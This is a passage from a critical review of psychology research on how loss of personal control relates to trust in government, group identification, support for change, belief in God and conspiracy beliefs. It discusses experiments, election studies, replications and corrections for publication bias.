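These experiments are less useful for distinguishing the two theories, because feeling powerless is close to feeling a lack of personal control, and a powerless person need not depend on anyone in particular. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* explains the proposed effect much as compensatory control theorists would, on the grounds that trusting a government can help restore a sense of control. The 2011 experiments are better evidence for the dependence account because they varied how much people relied on a specific authority.

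### Trusting the government and avoiding the news

Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay used the idea of dependence to explain why people stay ignorant about problems that affect them. They proposed that a person who understands little about the economy feels helpless and therefore dependent on the government, and that this dependence makes her trust the government more. In their account, she then avoids any news that could shake that trust, even in a recession, when she has more reason to learn about the economy.

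In the first study, 48 Canadian undergraduates read about two obscure experimental energy sources, plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion. Half read plain descriptions and half read descriptions full of jargon. The students who read the jargon understood less but trusted the government agencies more to manage the technology, averaging 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.39 for the others (*d* = 0.61). If the true effect is that large, an experiment with 48 people would detect it only a little more than half the time.

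In a second experiment, 46 undergraduates read either a complex or a simpler description of a biofuel, then rated how well pictures represented the relationship between the government and the public. Those who read the complex description gave higher ratings to pictures of dependence (5.13 against 4.28), but not to pictures of affection or equality. They also trusted the government more to manage the fuel (5.37 against 4.53), and the ratings of dependence statistically explained part of this difference.

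The researchers tested the whole sequence on 58 Canadians in the spring of 2010, during the economic downturn. Participants read either a simple account of the economy taken from a blog or a complex one taken from a book on economics. They then answered questions about each step in turn:

| Measure | Simple account | Complex account |
|---|---|---|
| Steps they could take to get through the recession (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 |
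| Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| Trust in the government to manage the economy (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| Wish to avoid news about the economy (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The steps on the list were everyday ones such as growing food or walking dogs, so a passage about nonlinear systems had apparently made people feel less able to do things that require no knowledge of economics. The order in which dependence, trust and avoidance occur is less certain. Shepherd and Kay's proposed order fitted the data better than two alternatives, but they had randomly assigned only the reading, so the links between these three are correlations in a small sample.

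Two other studies looked more closely at avoidance. In one, 163 Americans rated how complex they found the management of natural resources, then read that the country had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. People who found the subject more complex were more inclined to avoid learning about a shortage, but only if they had read the 40-year figure.

In the other, 197 Americans read a simple or complex account of the economy in early 2011 and then rated their interest in articles with positive, negative or vague headlines. Among people who felt most affected by the recession, the complex account increased avoidance of the negative and vague headlines but not of the positive ones. People who felt less affected were more interested in the negative headlines after reading the complex account. Shepherd and Kay had predicted avoidance among the most affected people, but their theory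 doesn't explain why the less affected became more interested.

The researchers interpret the avoidance of bad news as a way to protect faith in the government. A separate group of 62 people had rated how much each headline seemed to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. Negative headlines averaged 4.80 out of 9, vague ones 3.46 and positive ones 3.03. But negative headlines are also more depressing, so a worried person might skip them to protect her mood, whatever she thinks of the government. The small difference between the ratings for vague and positive headlines does little to rule this out.

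Shepherd and Kay also suggest that avoidance keeps people ignorant, which makes them more dependent still, but they did not follow anyone over time to check this. They acknowledge that some people respond to a confusing or worsening problem by seeking information or protesting, and expect personality to explain part of the difference.

### Prudence or motivated belief

The main objection to these experiments is that people who need an authority may defer to it for good reasons, rather than to protect themselves from an uncomfortable thought. An employee who can't afford to lose her job is wise to call her boss fair and agree to his extra requests. A student who can't follow a description of plasma fusion is sensible to leave it to people who can.

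Jost counts Mitchell and Tetlock, who wrote *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations* (2009), among the sceptics who accept that people absorb favourable beliefs about the system from those around them but doubt that people are motivated to hold these beliefs. Shepherd and Kay partly agree. They say that the step from not understanding an issue to feeling dependent may involve no motive, and they claim a motive only for the steps from dependence to trust and from trust to avoidance.

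Defenders of the theory reply with evidence that people work to keep their faith in the system. Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, in *System Justification*, reviewed this evidence, and Jost's 2019 article groups it into five kinds:

- People who endorse system-justifying beliefs tend to score higher on measures of self-deception.
- People defend the system when someone criticises or threatens it, unless they have already had a chance to affirm that it is good.
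- System justification behaves in several ways like the pursuit of a goal.
- People process information selectively to reach conclusions that favour the system.
- People will put effort into maintaining the system's legitimacy.

Jost counts at least 38 published experiments of the second kind alone. In some, reminders of terrorist attacks in Madrid led people to see Germany's political system as more legitimate. Participants had nothing to gain by praising the German state in a questionnaire, so prudence is a poor explanation. But most of this evidence concerns threats to the system, so it makes a motive to defend the system more plausible but doesn't show that *dependence* triggers that motive.

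Prudence can explain why dependent people in the 2011 experiments complied with extra requests, but it explains less well why they thought they had received a better outcome than others who received the same one, unless they were telling the authority what it wanted to hear. In the biofuel experiment, confused students were also more supportive of letting politicians rather than scientists make the final decisions on energy (4.17 against 3.37 out of 9). A prudent person who doesn't understand a fuel would defer to the scientists. Both averages were below the midpoint of 5, though, so neither group liked the arrangement much.

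Avoiding bad news is the hardest behaviour to explain as prudence. Someone who relies on a single bank has more reason than other people to want to know if it is about to fail. If dependent people turn away from such warnings, they are probably protecting a belief or a mood. But a person who can do nothing about the bank loses little by not knowing, and the participants who avoided economic news had just read something that made them feel helpless. Experimenters could test the objection more directly by ending people's dependence and then asking for their views in private. Sincere belief should fade more slowly than prudent deference, which should vanish at once.

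### Tests by other researchers

No independent team is known to have repeated the 2011, 2012 or 2015 experiments with their original procedures. Shepherd's doctoral thesis reports seven studies of the same sequence from ignorance to avoidance, but Shepherd was one of the original researchers.

The closest independent test went against the theory. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, gave 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia a story about a flood in their region. In the high-dependence version, the flood had damaged the family's house and left them short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence version, the family had lost only a car they used at weekends. The story also varied in whether the government consulted the victims, whether it helped everyone in need, and whether the participant's own family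 received help.

Students then rated seven statements about the government's legitimacy, such as that they would trust it and that its decisions deserved respect. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.74 in the high-dependence version and 3.97 in the low-dependence one. Dependence lowered ratings in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia and made no reliable difference in France or Poland. The other factors had larger effects. Consulting the victims raised the average from 3.55 to 4.17, helping everyone in need raised it from 3.41 to 4.31, and helping the participant's family raised it from 3.63 to 4.08.

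Mazepus and van Leeuwen suggest that dependence either has no effect on legitimacy or has one only in North America, where researchers did most of the supporting studies. Their experiment also differed from the earlier work because the students only imagined a flood, whereas the 2011 researchers asked Californians about a real water shortage. Imagining a need for help may not produce the discomfort that is supposed to drive the effect. Some students may also have expected an insurer, rather than the government, to pay for the car.

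In two experiments, van Prooijen, van den Bos and Wilke (2007) found signs that dependence can make people expect less of an authority. They varied whether an authority let people voice their opinions. Having a say did less to improve people's view of the procedure when they depended strongly on the authority. The researchers explain this by proposing that such people assume the authority may ignore them anyway. People could assume this and still think the authority legitimate, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that dependence leads people to take a flattering view of those in charge.

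In the flood experiment, dependence made students resent the government and see it as less legitimate only when their families received no help. When their families did receive help, the more dependent students rated the government about the same as the less dependent ones did, although system justification theory predicts that they would rate it higher.

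## The view that loss of control turns people to their group and to change

Immo Fritsche, a social psychologist at Leipzig University, and his colleagues argue that people who lose personal control turn first to the groups they belong to, and only later, if at all, to outside powers. Suppose a shipyard closes and a welder cannot find another job whatever he does. He may feel helpless as an individual but still believe that the shipyard's workers can force the owner to reopen it by acting together. If he thinks of himself as one of those workers, he can feel that he has some control.

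Fritsche sets out this idea, called group-based control theory, in *Agency Through the We* (2022). People define themselves both as individuals ("I") and as members of groups ("we"), and according to the theory they want to feel able to act as both. A group is agentic if it has its own goals, acts on them and has an effect on the world. The theory predicts that people who lack personal control will identify more strongly with agentic groups and follow their norms more closely. Reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom, differs in that a person can act on it alone.

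In *Striving for group agency* (2015), Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker reported that threatening people's sense of control made agentic groups more attractive to them. In a 2017 experiment on norms by Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas, German students who had thought about their lack of control gave more support to changes in university teaching that most German students favoured, but not to changes that only foreign students favoured.

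### Group first, order second

Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas (2024), in *To change, but not to preserve!*, describe two ways of restoring control. Primary control means influencing events, alone or as a member of a group. Secondary control means making the world seem orderly, for example by trusting God or the government. They expect people to prefer primary control and to fall back on secondary control when acting seems futile. The welder would look to the state for order only after giving up on the workers. On this view, compensatory control theory describes what people do when they have no group that can act.

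Fritsche also offers a different explanation of some earlier findings. He thinks it is hard to tell whether people who support their government are relying on an outside power or backing representatives of their own group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *‘Not Me, but We’*. Participants in the 2008 experiment who defended their country's political system may have been defending their own group.

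Belief in God is harder to explain this way. If people turned to God because they identified with a religious community, they should also become more religious in general. In the 2008 study, threatening people's sense of control raised their belief in a controlling God but not their general religiosity. The much larger replication did not find the increase in belief in a controlling God.

Support for hierarchy could fit either theory. *Collective Spirit or False Consciousness?*, a project summary from Germany's national research foundation (DFG), reports that reminding people of low control increased their support for hierarchies only when this implied that their own group could act. Friesen had found that a control threat made unstructured hierarchies less appealing, which he took as evidence that people want order. But a group with a confused chain of command is also bad at getting things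 done. The project summary lists further experiments to test whether people turn to outside order at all when their group cannot act.

### Why change should restore more control

Stollberg and her co-authors give several reasons why pursuing change should make a group seem more agentic than preserving what exists. A group that wants change has a new state to aim for, while a group that wants to keep things as they are is trying to avoid a loss. Observers can attribute preservation to habit, convention or outside pressure, but are more likely to attribute a push for change to the group's own will. Change also leaves visible results. If a students' union wins new exam rules, its members can see what they achieved, whereas the old rules might have stayed in place without the union's efforts.

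This argument is strongest when the existing arrangement would survive without anyone defending it. In 2016, hundreds of thousands of French people protested to stop a reform of labour law. They had a shared goal and a powerful opponent, and a victory would have been easy to see. Overcoming opposition may therefore show a group's agency whether the group wants change or wants to prevent it.

### Elections in Spain and France

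Rodríguez-López, Fritsche and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments around elections. They expected people who lacked control to turn against established parties that seemed to have left the nation unable to act. Participants rated how close they felt to each party, how likely they were to vote for it, and how much they thought it would improve the economy. The researchers averaged these ratings into a support score from 0 to 100.

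The table shows support for the traditional right-wing party, which was the Partido Popular (PP) in Spain and Les Républicains in France. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in Study 3 among people who read that the nation could act (*p* = .060).

| Study | Place and date | Participants | High control | Low control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Andalusia, March 2015 | 146 | 22.8 | 10.0 |
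| 2 | Spain, June 2016 | 88 | Higher | Lower |
| 3, nation seems unable to act | Spain, October 2016 | About 140 across both rows | 20.4 | 28.9 |
| 3, nation seems able to act | Spain, October 2016 | | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| 4 | France, May 2017 | 75 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | Spain, June 2017 | 208 | 30.2 | 23.4 |

In Study 1, the 2015 experiment, the low-control group also scored lower on system justification than the high-control group. Compensatory control theorists would expect low control to raise system justification, at least among people who trust the system. But the neutral group's support for the PP (15.7), like its system justification score, fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from the low-control group's.

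The first two studies may not have tested a loss of personal control. Both used a text about control over the economic crisis, but the text did not change how much control participants felt over their own lives. The PP was governing Spain at the time, so a text about an uncontrollable crisis may have made its government look ineffective. Rodríguez-López and colleagues themselves suggest that the task may have led people to blame the ruling parties.

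It is also unclear whether participants wanted change or simply liked one party less. In Study 1, support for the new parties did not reliably rise, and support for the Socialists did not reliably fall, although they had governed Andalusia for 37 years. In Study 2, low control did not increase support for a reform that would make seats in parliament more proportional to votes.

In the later studies, participants described things in their own lives that they could or could not control. The researchers ran Study 3 during a political deadlock, after two elections had failed to produce a government. Participants also read about Spain's war with France in the early nineteenth century. One version stressed that the Spanish had failed to stop a French king from being crowned, and the other that they had deposed him. Among those who read about the failure, low control *increased* support for the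 governing PP.

Rodríguez-López and colleagues attribute this reversal to the deadlock, since only the PP could realistically form a government. People may have seen voting for the PP as the best way for Spain to act, which would be group-based control. Or they may have given up on collective action and settled for order, as compensatory control theory would predict. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both lead to more support for the PP.

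In France, by contrast, change was already under way. Neither of the two traditional parties, Les Républicains and the governing Socialists, had reached the second round of the 2017 presidential election, and Emmanuel Macron had won with a new party. All participants in Study 4 read about the failed labour protests, which should have made the French seem unable to act. Low control reduced support for Les Républicains, but only after the researchers adjusted for how participants had voted in that election. Without this adjustment, the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = .156). Support for the Socialists did not change reliably.

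Study 5 tested whether the prospect of change explained the different results in Spain and France. All participants read about the Spanish failure against the French king, then read experts who recommended either changing the government in a crisis or keeping it. If the prospect of change explained the results, low control should have reduced support for the PP among people who read the case for change and increased it among those who read the case for keeping the government. Low control reduced support overall, and the experts' advice did not significantly alter this effect (*p* = .434). The reduction was statistically significant only among people who read the case for change, but significance in one group and not the other does not show that the groups differ. The reversal in Study 3 therefore remains unexplained.

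The significant differences in the table have *p*-values between .018 and .045. Studies with enough power to detect a real effect usually produce some much smaller values. The samples were small, the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and each study measured support for several parties, which made it more likely that a significant result would occur by chance. Only Study 4 showed that the task lowered people's current sense of control over their lives (3.82 against 4.61 out of 7). The five studies give reason to doubt that a control threat generally increases support for established parties, but they are weak evidence that it creates a desire for change.

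### Following the group towards change

Stollberg and colleagues compared change with preservation more directly in two experiments published in 2024. German students wrote about two aspects of their lives that made them feel either helpless or powerful. They then read three proposals, on free research, the range of degree subjects and student mobility. One proposal was the group norm, supported by 82% of German students but few Polish or Czech ones. The other two had support from 40–50% of students in each country. The researchers described the same proposals to some students as changes and to others as ways to preserve current practice.

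Students rated their attitude to each proposal and their willingness to act for it, for example by signing a petition or joining a demonstration. The researchers expected students who felt helpless to follow the group norm when it called for change, but not when it called for preservation.

In the first experiment, with 177 students, the predicted effect was close to zero for both attitudes and willingness to act (η² = .001 for each). Eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of variation in scores that an effect accounts for, so the predicted effect accounted for about 0.1%. Students generally preferred proposals to preserve current practice, whatever they had written about control (η² = .05 for attitudes and .03 for willingness to act).

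The researchers then looked at how strongly students identified with German students. When the proposals called for change, strong identifiers who had written about feeling helpless were 0.92 points higher on the seven-point scale in willingness to act for the group's proposal than for the others (*p* = .045). The difference in attitudes was 0.65 points and just missed significance. When the proposals called for preservation, these students did not favour the group's proposal. This fits the theory, in which a group can restore people's sense of control only if they see themselves as part of it. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they call the result preliminary.

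For the second experiment, with 178 students, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and sharpened the contrast between the proposals. When the group's proposal called for change, the other two called for preservation, and vice versa. This time the predicted interaction was significant for willingness to act (η² = .03, *p* = .033) and just missed significance for attitudes (η² = .02, *p* = .059). How strongly students identified with the group no longer mattered.

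These are the average ratings of willingness to act among students who had written about feeling helpless:

| What the group's proposal called for | Group's proposal | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 4.51 | 3.89 (preservation) |
| Preservation | 3.89 | 4.40 (change) |

The students were more willing to act for change than for preservation, whether or not their group backed it. Willingness to act for change averaged 4.51 with the group's backing and 4.40 without it, while willingness to act for preservation averaged 3.89 either way. Because the group's proposal always had the opposite aim to the others, the interaction the researchers tested shows whether low control increased the preference for change over preservation, and does not show that students conformed to their group.

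The second experiment is therefore better evidence that low control can make people favour change than that they do so to act through a group. Stollberg and her co-authors suggest that students may have interpreted 50% support as a moderate norm, or hoped to make change the group's future norm. Both explanations are possible, but they came after the results. Helpless students also did not support the group's change proposal significantly more than powerful students did (4.51 against 3.94, *p* = .133), and neither experiment included a neutral comparison group.

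### Tests published in 2025 and 2026

If people turn to agentic groups to regain control, then thinking as a member of such a group should make them feel more in control. Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen (2025) tested this in *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes*, with three preregistered experiments and 733 people. Populists describe "the people" as united, good and at odds with a corrupt elite, which makes the people sound like an agentic group. All participants argued against raising the retirement age to 75. Some had to use this populist style, while others had to present their position as one of many legitimate views.

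In the first two experiments, people who argued in the populist style felt more in control overall (3.65 versus 3.42 out of 5, and 4.87 versus 4.68 out of 7). But these differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how comfortable participants felt with their assigned style, and the registered plan did not include this adjustment. It may have distorted the comparison, because the style itself affected comfort. People who feel at ease making populist arguments may also be more confident in general.

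The third experiment avoided this problem, since both groups felt equally comfortable. Populist arguing made people feel more able to achieve things with the slogans they had written (5.14 against 4.91 out of 7), with or without the adjustment, but it did not reliably raise their overall sense of control. The researchers had also predicted a larger benefit for people who had just recalled lacking control, but these people reported almost the same overall control whichever style they used (5.01 against 5.04). None of the three experiments found a reliable increase in how much control people attributed to their group, although the researchers note that they measured this last, when the effect may have faded.

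Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026), in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, tested an extension of the theory in five studies. They reasoned that people who lack control should remember their group's norms more accurately because they want to follow those norms. None of the studies found convincing evidence of this.

The second of these studies, which they ran during the 2016 European football championship, also tested conformity itself. The 108 German participants saw betting odds suggesting that Germans were either more or less optimistic about their team than people abroad. Those who had thought about their lack of control did not follow the German view significantly more than the high-control group did (*p* = .347), though the test had a power of only 16%. They also identified *less* with Germans (2.83 against 3.80 out of 7). Czepluch and colleagues point out that left-leaning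 German students often reject national identity, especially at a time of sharp division over refugees. If that explains the result, researchers using the theory need to specify in advance which group people will turn to, since almost everyone belongs to several.

Research on protesters also complicates the theory. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* cites evidence that people who protest against injustice are generally more confident than others that they can influence their own lives, while violent action is more common among groups that feel powerless. Protest may have given these people confidence, as group-based control theory would predict. But confident people may also be more likely to protest, in which case people who have lost control would often not protest.

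### How compensatory control theorists can respond

Compensatory control theorists do not appear to have replied directly to these experiments. According to Stollberg and her co-authors, these theorists generally hold that people who lack control resist change because it is unpredictable, unless they think it is inevitable. This could explain the French result. The leader of a new party had just won the presidency, so withdrawing support from Les Républicains may have been a way to accept a change that had already happened.

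Distrust could explain why low control did not increase support for the PP in Spain. The 2008 experiments suggested that a control threat increases support for a government only among people who trust it, and Spaniards were deeply dissatisfied with theirs after the financial crisis. Distrust would not explain why support fell, unless the high-control task had raised it. The results from the neutral group in Study 1 cannot rule out that possibility.

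They could also argue that people value groups for their stability. Rodríguez-López and colleagues cite Devon Proudfoot and Aaron Kay (2018), who proposed that belonging to a stable organisation can sustain a person's sense of control. In Study 5, low-control participants identified more with Spain after reading the case for keeping the government than after reading the one for changing it (4.97 versus 4.33 out of 7). Fritsche's side can reply that a stable nation also looks more capable of acting.

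The German students are the hardest for compensatory control theory to explain, because they favoured changes that nobody had forced on them. Its defenders could say that modest proposals about research or student mobility do not make the world less orderly. An experiment could test this by offering people who lack control two versions of a change that their group could carry out, one with a fixed timetable and one with an unpredictable course. Compensatory control theorists would expect a control threat to increase support only for the first, while group-based control theorists would expect it to increase support for both.

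## Whether the laboratory effects hold up

Compensatory control theorists and their rivals have relied on experiments that try to weaken people's sense of control with a few minutes of writing or reading. Most of the early experiments were small. Since 2018, researchers have repeated several of them, or run close variants, with far more participants, and most of the effects have disappeared. It is hard to tell whether the problem is the theory or the tasks.

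### The replication of the God experiment

Hoogeveen and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests. It was a registered report, so reviewers agreed to the hypotheses and planned analysis before anyone collected data. Aaron Kay, who led the 2008 study, was one of the four authors, so he accepted the test before he knew the results. A Dutch research agency recruited 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, with average ages of 58 and 50.

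| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high-control and low-control groups | 214 and 224 | 197 and 194 |
| Belief in a controlling God, high-control group (1 to 7) | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Belief in a controlling God, low-control group (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.37 |
| Bayes factor for no effect on belief | 5.41 | 11.16 |
| Effect of the task on control over life now (*d*) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
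| Bayes factor for no effect on control over life now | 8.79 | 4.06 |

In the United States, the low-control group believed slightly more in a controlling God than the comparison group did, and in the Netherlands it believed slightly less. Both differences were tiny compared with the spread of individual answers, which varied by about two points around the average. The American data would leave a reader who began undecided about 92% confident that the task had no effect.

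The belief scale seems to have worked. Religious people scored much higher than others, and women scored higher than men, as they do in most surveys of religion. The American data also gave evidence against the idea that the task affected only religious people, who might be the only ones for whom God is a plausible source of order. Those data were about ten times more likely if religiosity made no difference to the effect than if it did. The Dutch data favored a difference, but too weakly to support a conclusion.

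Seventy people, 55 of them Dutch, said they could not think of a suitable event. Leaving them out did not change the result in either country.

Those who did recall an event mostly followed the instructions. In the Dutch sample, people rated their control over the event at 5.62 out of 7 in the high-control group and 2.85 in the low-control group, and the gap was larger in the American sample. But the two groups felt almost equally in control of their lives afterwards. Under the plan everyone had agreed to, this meant the task had failed to threaten people's sense of control.

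Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that the 2008 argument for running the check separately cannot explain this result. That argument was that affirming God may already have restored people's sense of control, but their low-control group had not become more religious, so it had not compensated as the theory describes.

The task had no effect, but the researchers also measured whether people who generally felt less in control believed more strongly in a controlling God. They used Kendall's tau, which compares people two at a time. It is zero if the person who feels more in control is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker believer. The American value was −.144, so in about 57% of pairs (ignoring ties) the person who felt less in control was the stronger believer. The relationship is weak, but the data were 1,185 times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. In the Netherlands tau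 was −.010, and the data were about 12 times as likely if there is no relationship as if there is one.

### Why the original result was fragile

The 2008 result came from two groups of nine people. In a simple comparison of groups that small, the averages must differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. Adjusting for religiosity, as the original researchers did, lowers that threshold somewhat, but the experiment could still detect only a very large effect. Few psychologists would expect a short writing task to affect belief in God that much.

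Follow-up experiments, most of them by Kay and his colleagues, had made the effect look more reliable. Before running their own experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues pooled the earlier experiments on belief in a controlling God and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.96. But all but two of the follow-up experiments had fewer than 50 participants.

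The two larger studies, both by other teams, had conflicting results. One, a 2016 conference poster by Verburg and others, gave by far the strongest support for the effect, but its graph seemed to show an average of about 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7. Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote to ask about this and received no reply. In the other, Alper and Sümer (2017) reported that depriving people of control *lowered* belief in a controlling God among those who see themselves as independent of others.

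Pooling small experiments makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot correct for unpublished experiments. If researchers mostly submit experiments that find the expected effect, the average published effect will be too large, however many experiments are pooled.

### Correcting the 2015 estimate

The same problem affects the best-known summary of the field, a meta-analysis of 55 studies by Landau and colleagues. They found an average effect of *r* = .25 (Hoogeveen and colleagues cite it as .24) and no sign that leaving failed studies unpublished had inflated it.

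Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, repeated the analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias. The original analysis had overstated the studies' standard errors, possibly because of a coding mistake. A standard error shows how imprecise a study's estimate is, and small studies have large ones. If small studies are published only when they succeed, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Analysts look for that pattern, and wrong standard errors can hide it. With the standard errors corrected, the average effect was .26 before adjusting for missing studies and .186 after.

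For an experiment with two equal groups, the formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) converts these correlations to values of *d*. An *r* of .24 gives a *d* of 0.48 / 0.971, or 0.49, and an *r* of .186 gives 0.372 / 0.983, or 0.38.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or 15.7 / *d*². The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the aim of detecting a real effect 80% of the time.

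| Estimate | *r* | *d* | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 meta-analysis | .24 | 0.49 | about 65 |
| Corrected for publication bias | .186 | 0.38 | about 110 |

A drop of less than a quarter in the effect size therefore raises the required sample by about 70%. Hoogeveen and colleagues planned for the smaller effect and set a stricter target, an 80% chance of a Bayes factor above 10, which required 185 people per group. All four groups were larger than that.

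The corrected figure is also uncertain, because analysts who adjust for publication bias have to use the published studies to guess at the missing ones.

### Seeing patterns that are not there

The most famous experiments on pattern-seeking are the six that Whitson and Galinsky reported in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), published in the same year as the God experiment. They argued that people who cannot actually gain control try to gain it through perception, by seeing connections among unrelated things.

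| Experiment (people) | Threat to control | Outcome | Low control | Comparison | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29) | Random feedback on a puzzle | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | .045 |
| 2 (36) | Random feedback on a puzzle | Images seen in 12 pictures without any | 5.16 | 3.47 | .09 |
| 3 (41) | Recalling an event without control | Link seen between a superstitious act and its outcome | 4.92 | 3.50 | .05 |
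| 4 (25) | Recalling a threatening event without control | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | .04 |
| 5 (44) | Reading that the stock market is volatile | Bad news remembered about a company (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | .02 |
| 6 (50) | Recalling an event without control | Images seen in 12 pictures without any | 5.44 | 3.24 and 3.47 | .03 |

Several of the experiments were cleverly designed. In the fourth, everyone recalled a threatening event, and only their control over it differed, so fear alone could not explain the result. In the sixth, some people who had recalled lacking control then answered questions about a value that mattered to them. They saw no more images that weren't there (3.24 on average) than people who had done no recall task (3.47), which suggests that affirming that value had removed their need to find patterns.

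The stock market experiment is harder to interpret. Participants read about two companies with the same proportion of good and bad news, but twice as much news about one of them. In the volatile market, they remembered more bad news about the less-covered company than they had read, and 25% invested in it, compared with 58% in the stable market. Investors may become warier of unfamiliar companies when they read that the market is volatile, without feeling any less in control of their own lives.

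Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small. They argued that effects must be large to reach significance in small samples, and that the consistent results across six experiments supported their hypothesis.

That consistency is a reason for doubt. If the true effect were the corrected 0.38, each experiment would have had less than a 25% chance of detecting it, and the chance of at least five of the six doing so would be below 1 in 200. Either the true effects were much larger than later research suggests, or other attempts went unreported, or choices made during the analysis helped some results reach significance. The *p*-values are also close to the significance threshold, between .02 and .09, as they were in the Spanish and French election experiments.

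Van Elk and Lodder tested the idea in seven new experiments. Three measured magical thinking, two the tendency to detect an agent who isn't there, one conspiracy beliefs and one paranormal beliefs. The experiments used several tasks, which Bukowski and colleagues say included free recall, recall of unpleasant events, reading 64 short scenes and working on anagrams that have no solution. Overall, Van Elk and Lodder found no effect of threatening control, and their Bayesian analyses gave positive support to the view that none exists.

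Most of these experiments changed either the task or the outcome measure of the studies they followed up, which could explain why they failed to reproduce the effect. But the claim was that a lack of control makes people see patterns in general, so the effect should still appear when the puzzle is different.

Other attempts have produced contradictory results. In a Norwegian experiment, *Rationality and perception*, people in the low-control group performed worse on a pattern task and were *more* reluctant to report a pattern. *Lacking Control*, a short report of two experiments, offers one reason results might vary. People who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, while people who lacked it in a good situation saw far fewer than those with full control.

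If that finding is right, the positive version of the recall task should have little effect or even backfire. That would explain why the result on belief in God failed to replicate, but it would make the original result harder to explain, because Kay and his colleagues had also asked participants to recall positive events.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Believing in secret plots seems a natural response to helplessness, because it lets people see events as intended rather than accidental. Whitson and Galinsky's fourth and sixth experiments appeared to show this effect, since people who had recalled lacking control were more likely to suspect that others had coordinated against someone.

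Stojanov and colleagues objected to the measure. In one scenario, participants judged whether a rise in email traffic was connected to a missed promotion, but a person can suspect office politics without believing that a secret group rules the world. Stojanov and colleagues made a similar objection to an experiment by van Prooijen and Acker about a new metro line in Amsterdam. Participants judged whether city councillors had taken money from builders, which a sensible person may suspect because such corruption happens.

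In their own six experiments, Stojanov and colleagues measured conspiracy belief more directly. The first three used a scale of general claims, such as that a powerful entity controls major events. In the first experiment, participants recalled an event they had no control over. In the second, they had to list ten situations in their lives that they could not control. The third repeated the first without the manipulation check.

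Stojanov and colleagues found no effect of the tasks on conspiracy beliefs in any of the six experiments. Compared with the neutral group, the low-control group scored 0.33 points lower on the seven-point scale in the first experiment, 0.19 points higher in the second and 0.14 points higher in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. The fourth experiment asked about 15 specific theories, including a plot to create a world government. The last two tested whether the effect depends on how much control a theory offers, or on whether people have other ways to restore control.

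The first experiment matters most for judging the theory because its task did reduce people's sense of control. The low-control group felt nearly 0.6 standard deviations less in control of their lives than the neutral group, but did not believe more in conspiracies.

In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) then pooled the published and unpublished studies they could find. The average effect was *d* = −0.05, not significantly different from zero. Including unpublished work makes this estimate less likely than the 2015 one to be distorted by selective publication.

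Stojanov and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories are a poor way to compensate for lost control, because it isn't reassuring to believe that official explanations are false and hidden enemies are in charge. People who want an agent to act on their behalf would turn to a conspiracy theory only as a last resort. On this argument, the idea that people compensate for lost control could be wrong about conspiracy beliefs but still right about belief in God and support for government.

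The correlation between low control and conspiracy belief in the first experiment reappeared in the second, at about −.22. The same team later looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In *Perceived lack of control and conspiracy theory beliefs* (2022), Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt studied people during political strife and after a natural disaster, and found what they called limited support for it. According to PsyPost's *Perceived loss of control may lead to an increase in conspiracy theories* (2022), people affected by a tornado felt less in control, and those who felt less in control believed more in conspiracy theories about the weather.

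A tornado is a far stronger threat than a memory, so evidence from tornadoes is the kind the theory needs. But people aren't randomly assigned to experience one, and places in a tornado's path may differ from other places in income, education or trust. People who have just lived through extreme weather also think about it more and may come across more theories about it, whether or not their sense of control has changed.

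### Whether the theory or the task failed

Defenders of compensatory control theory can argue that the God replication did not test it, because the task did not lower people's sense of control. The Polish experiment by Bukowski and colleagues supports this argument, since the positive version of the task did not lower people's sense of control over their lives in that study either.

Poor checks on whether a manipulation works are common in social psychology, so the original researchers were not unusually careless. Bukowski and colleagues cite a review by Chester and Lasko of 348 experimental manipulations from a leading journal. For 48% of them, the only evidence researchers offered that the manipulation worked was that it looked reasonable.

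However, if the positive recall task does not lower personal control, the 2008 result is not evidence that low control increases belief in God either. Kay and his co-authors had reported in a pilot study that the task did lower it. Anyone who makes this defence must explain why the task lowered control in the pilot but not in three later samples, from the Netherlands, the United States and Poland.

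The defence also cannot explain the failure of the first conspiracy experiment, in which the sense of control did fall. A defender needs a separate explanation for that result, such as that conspiracies are not comforting. Each such explanation is plausible, but a theory that needs a new one for each failure predicts little.

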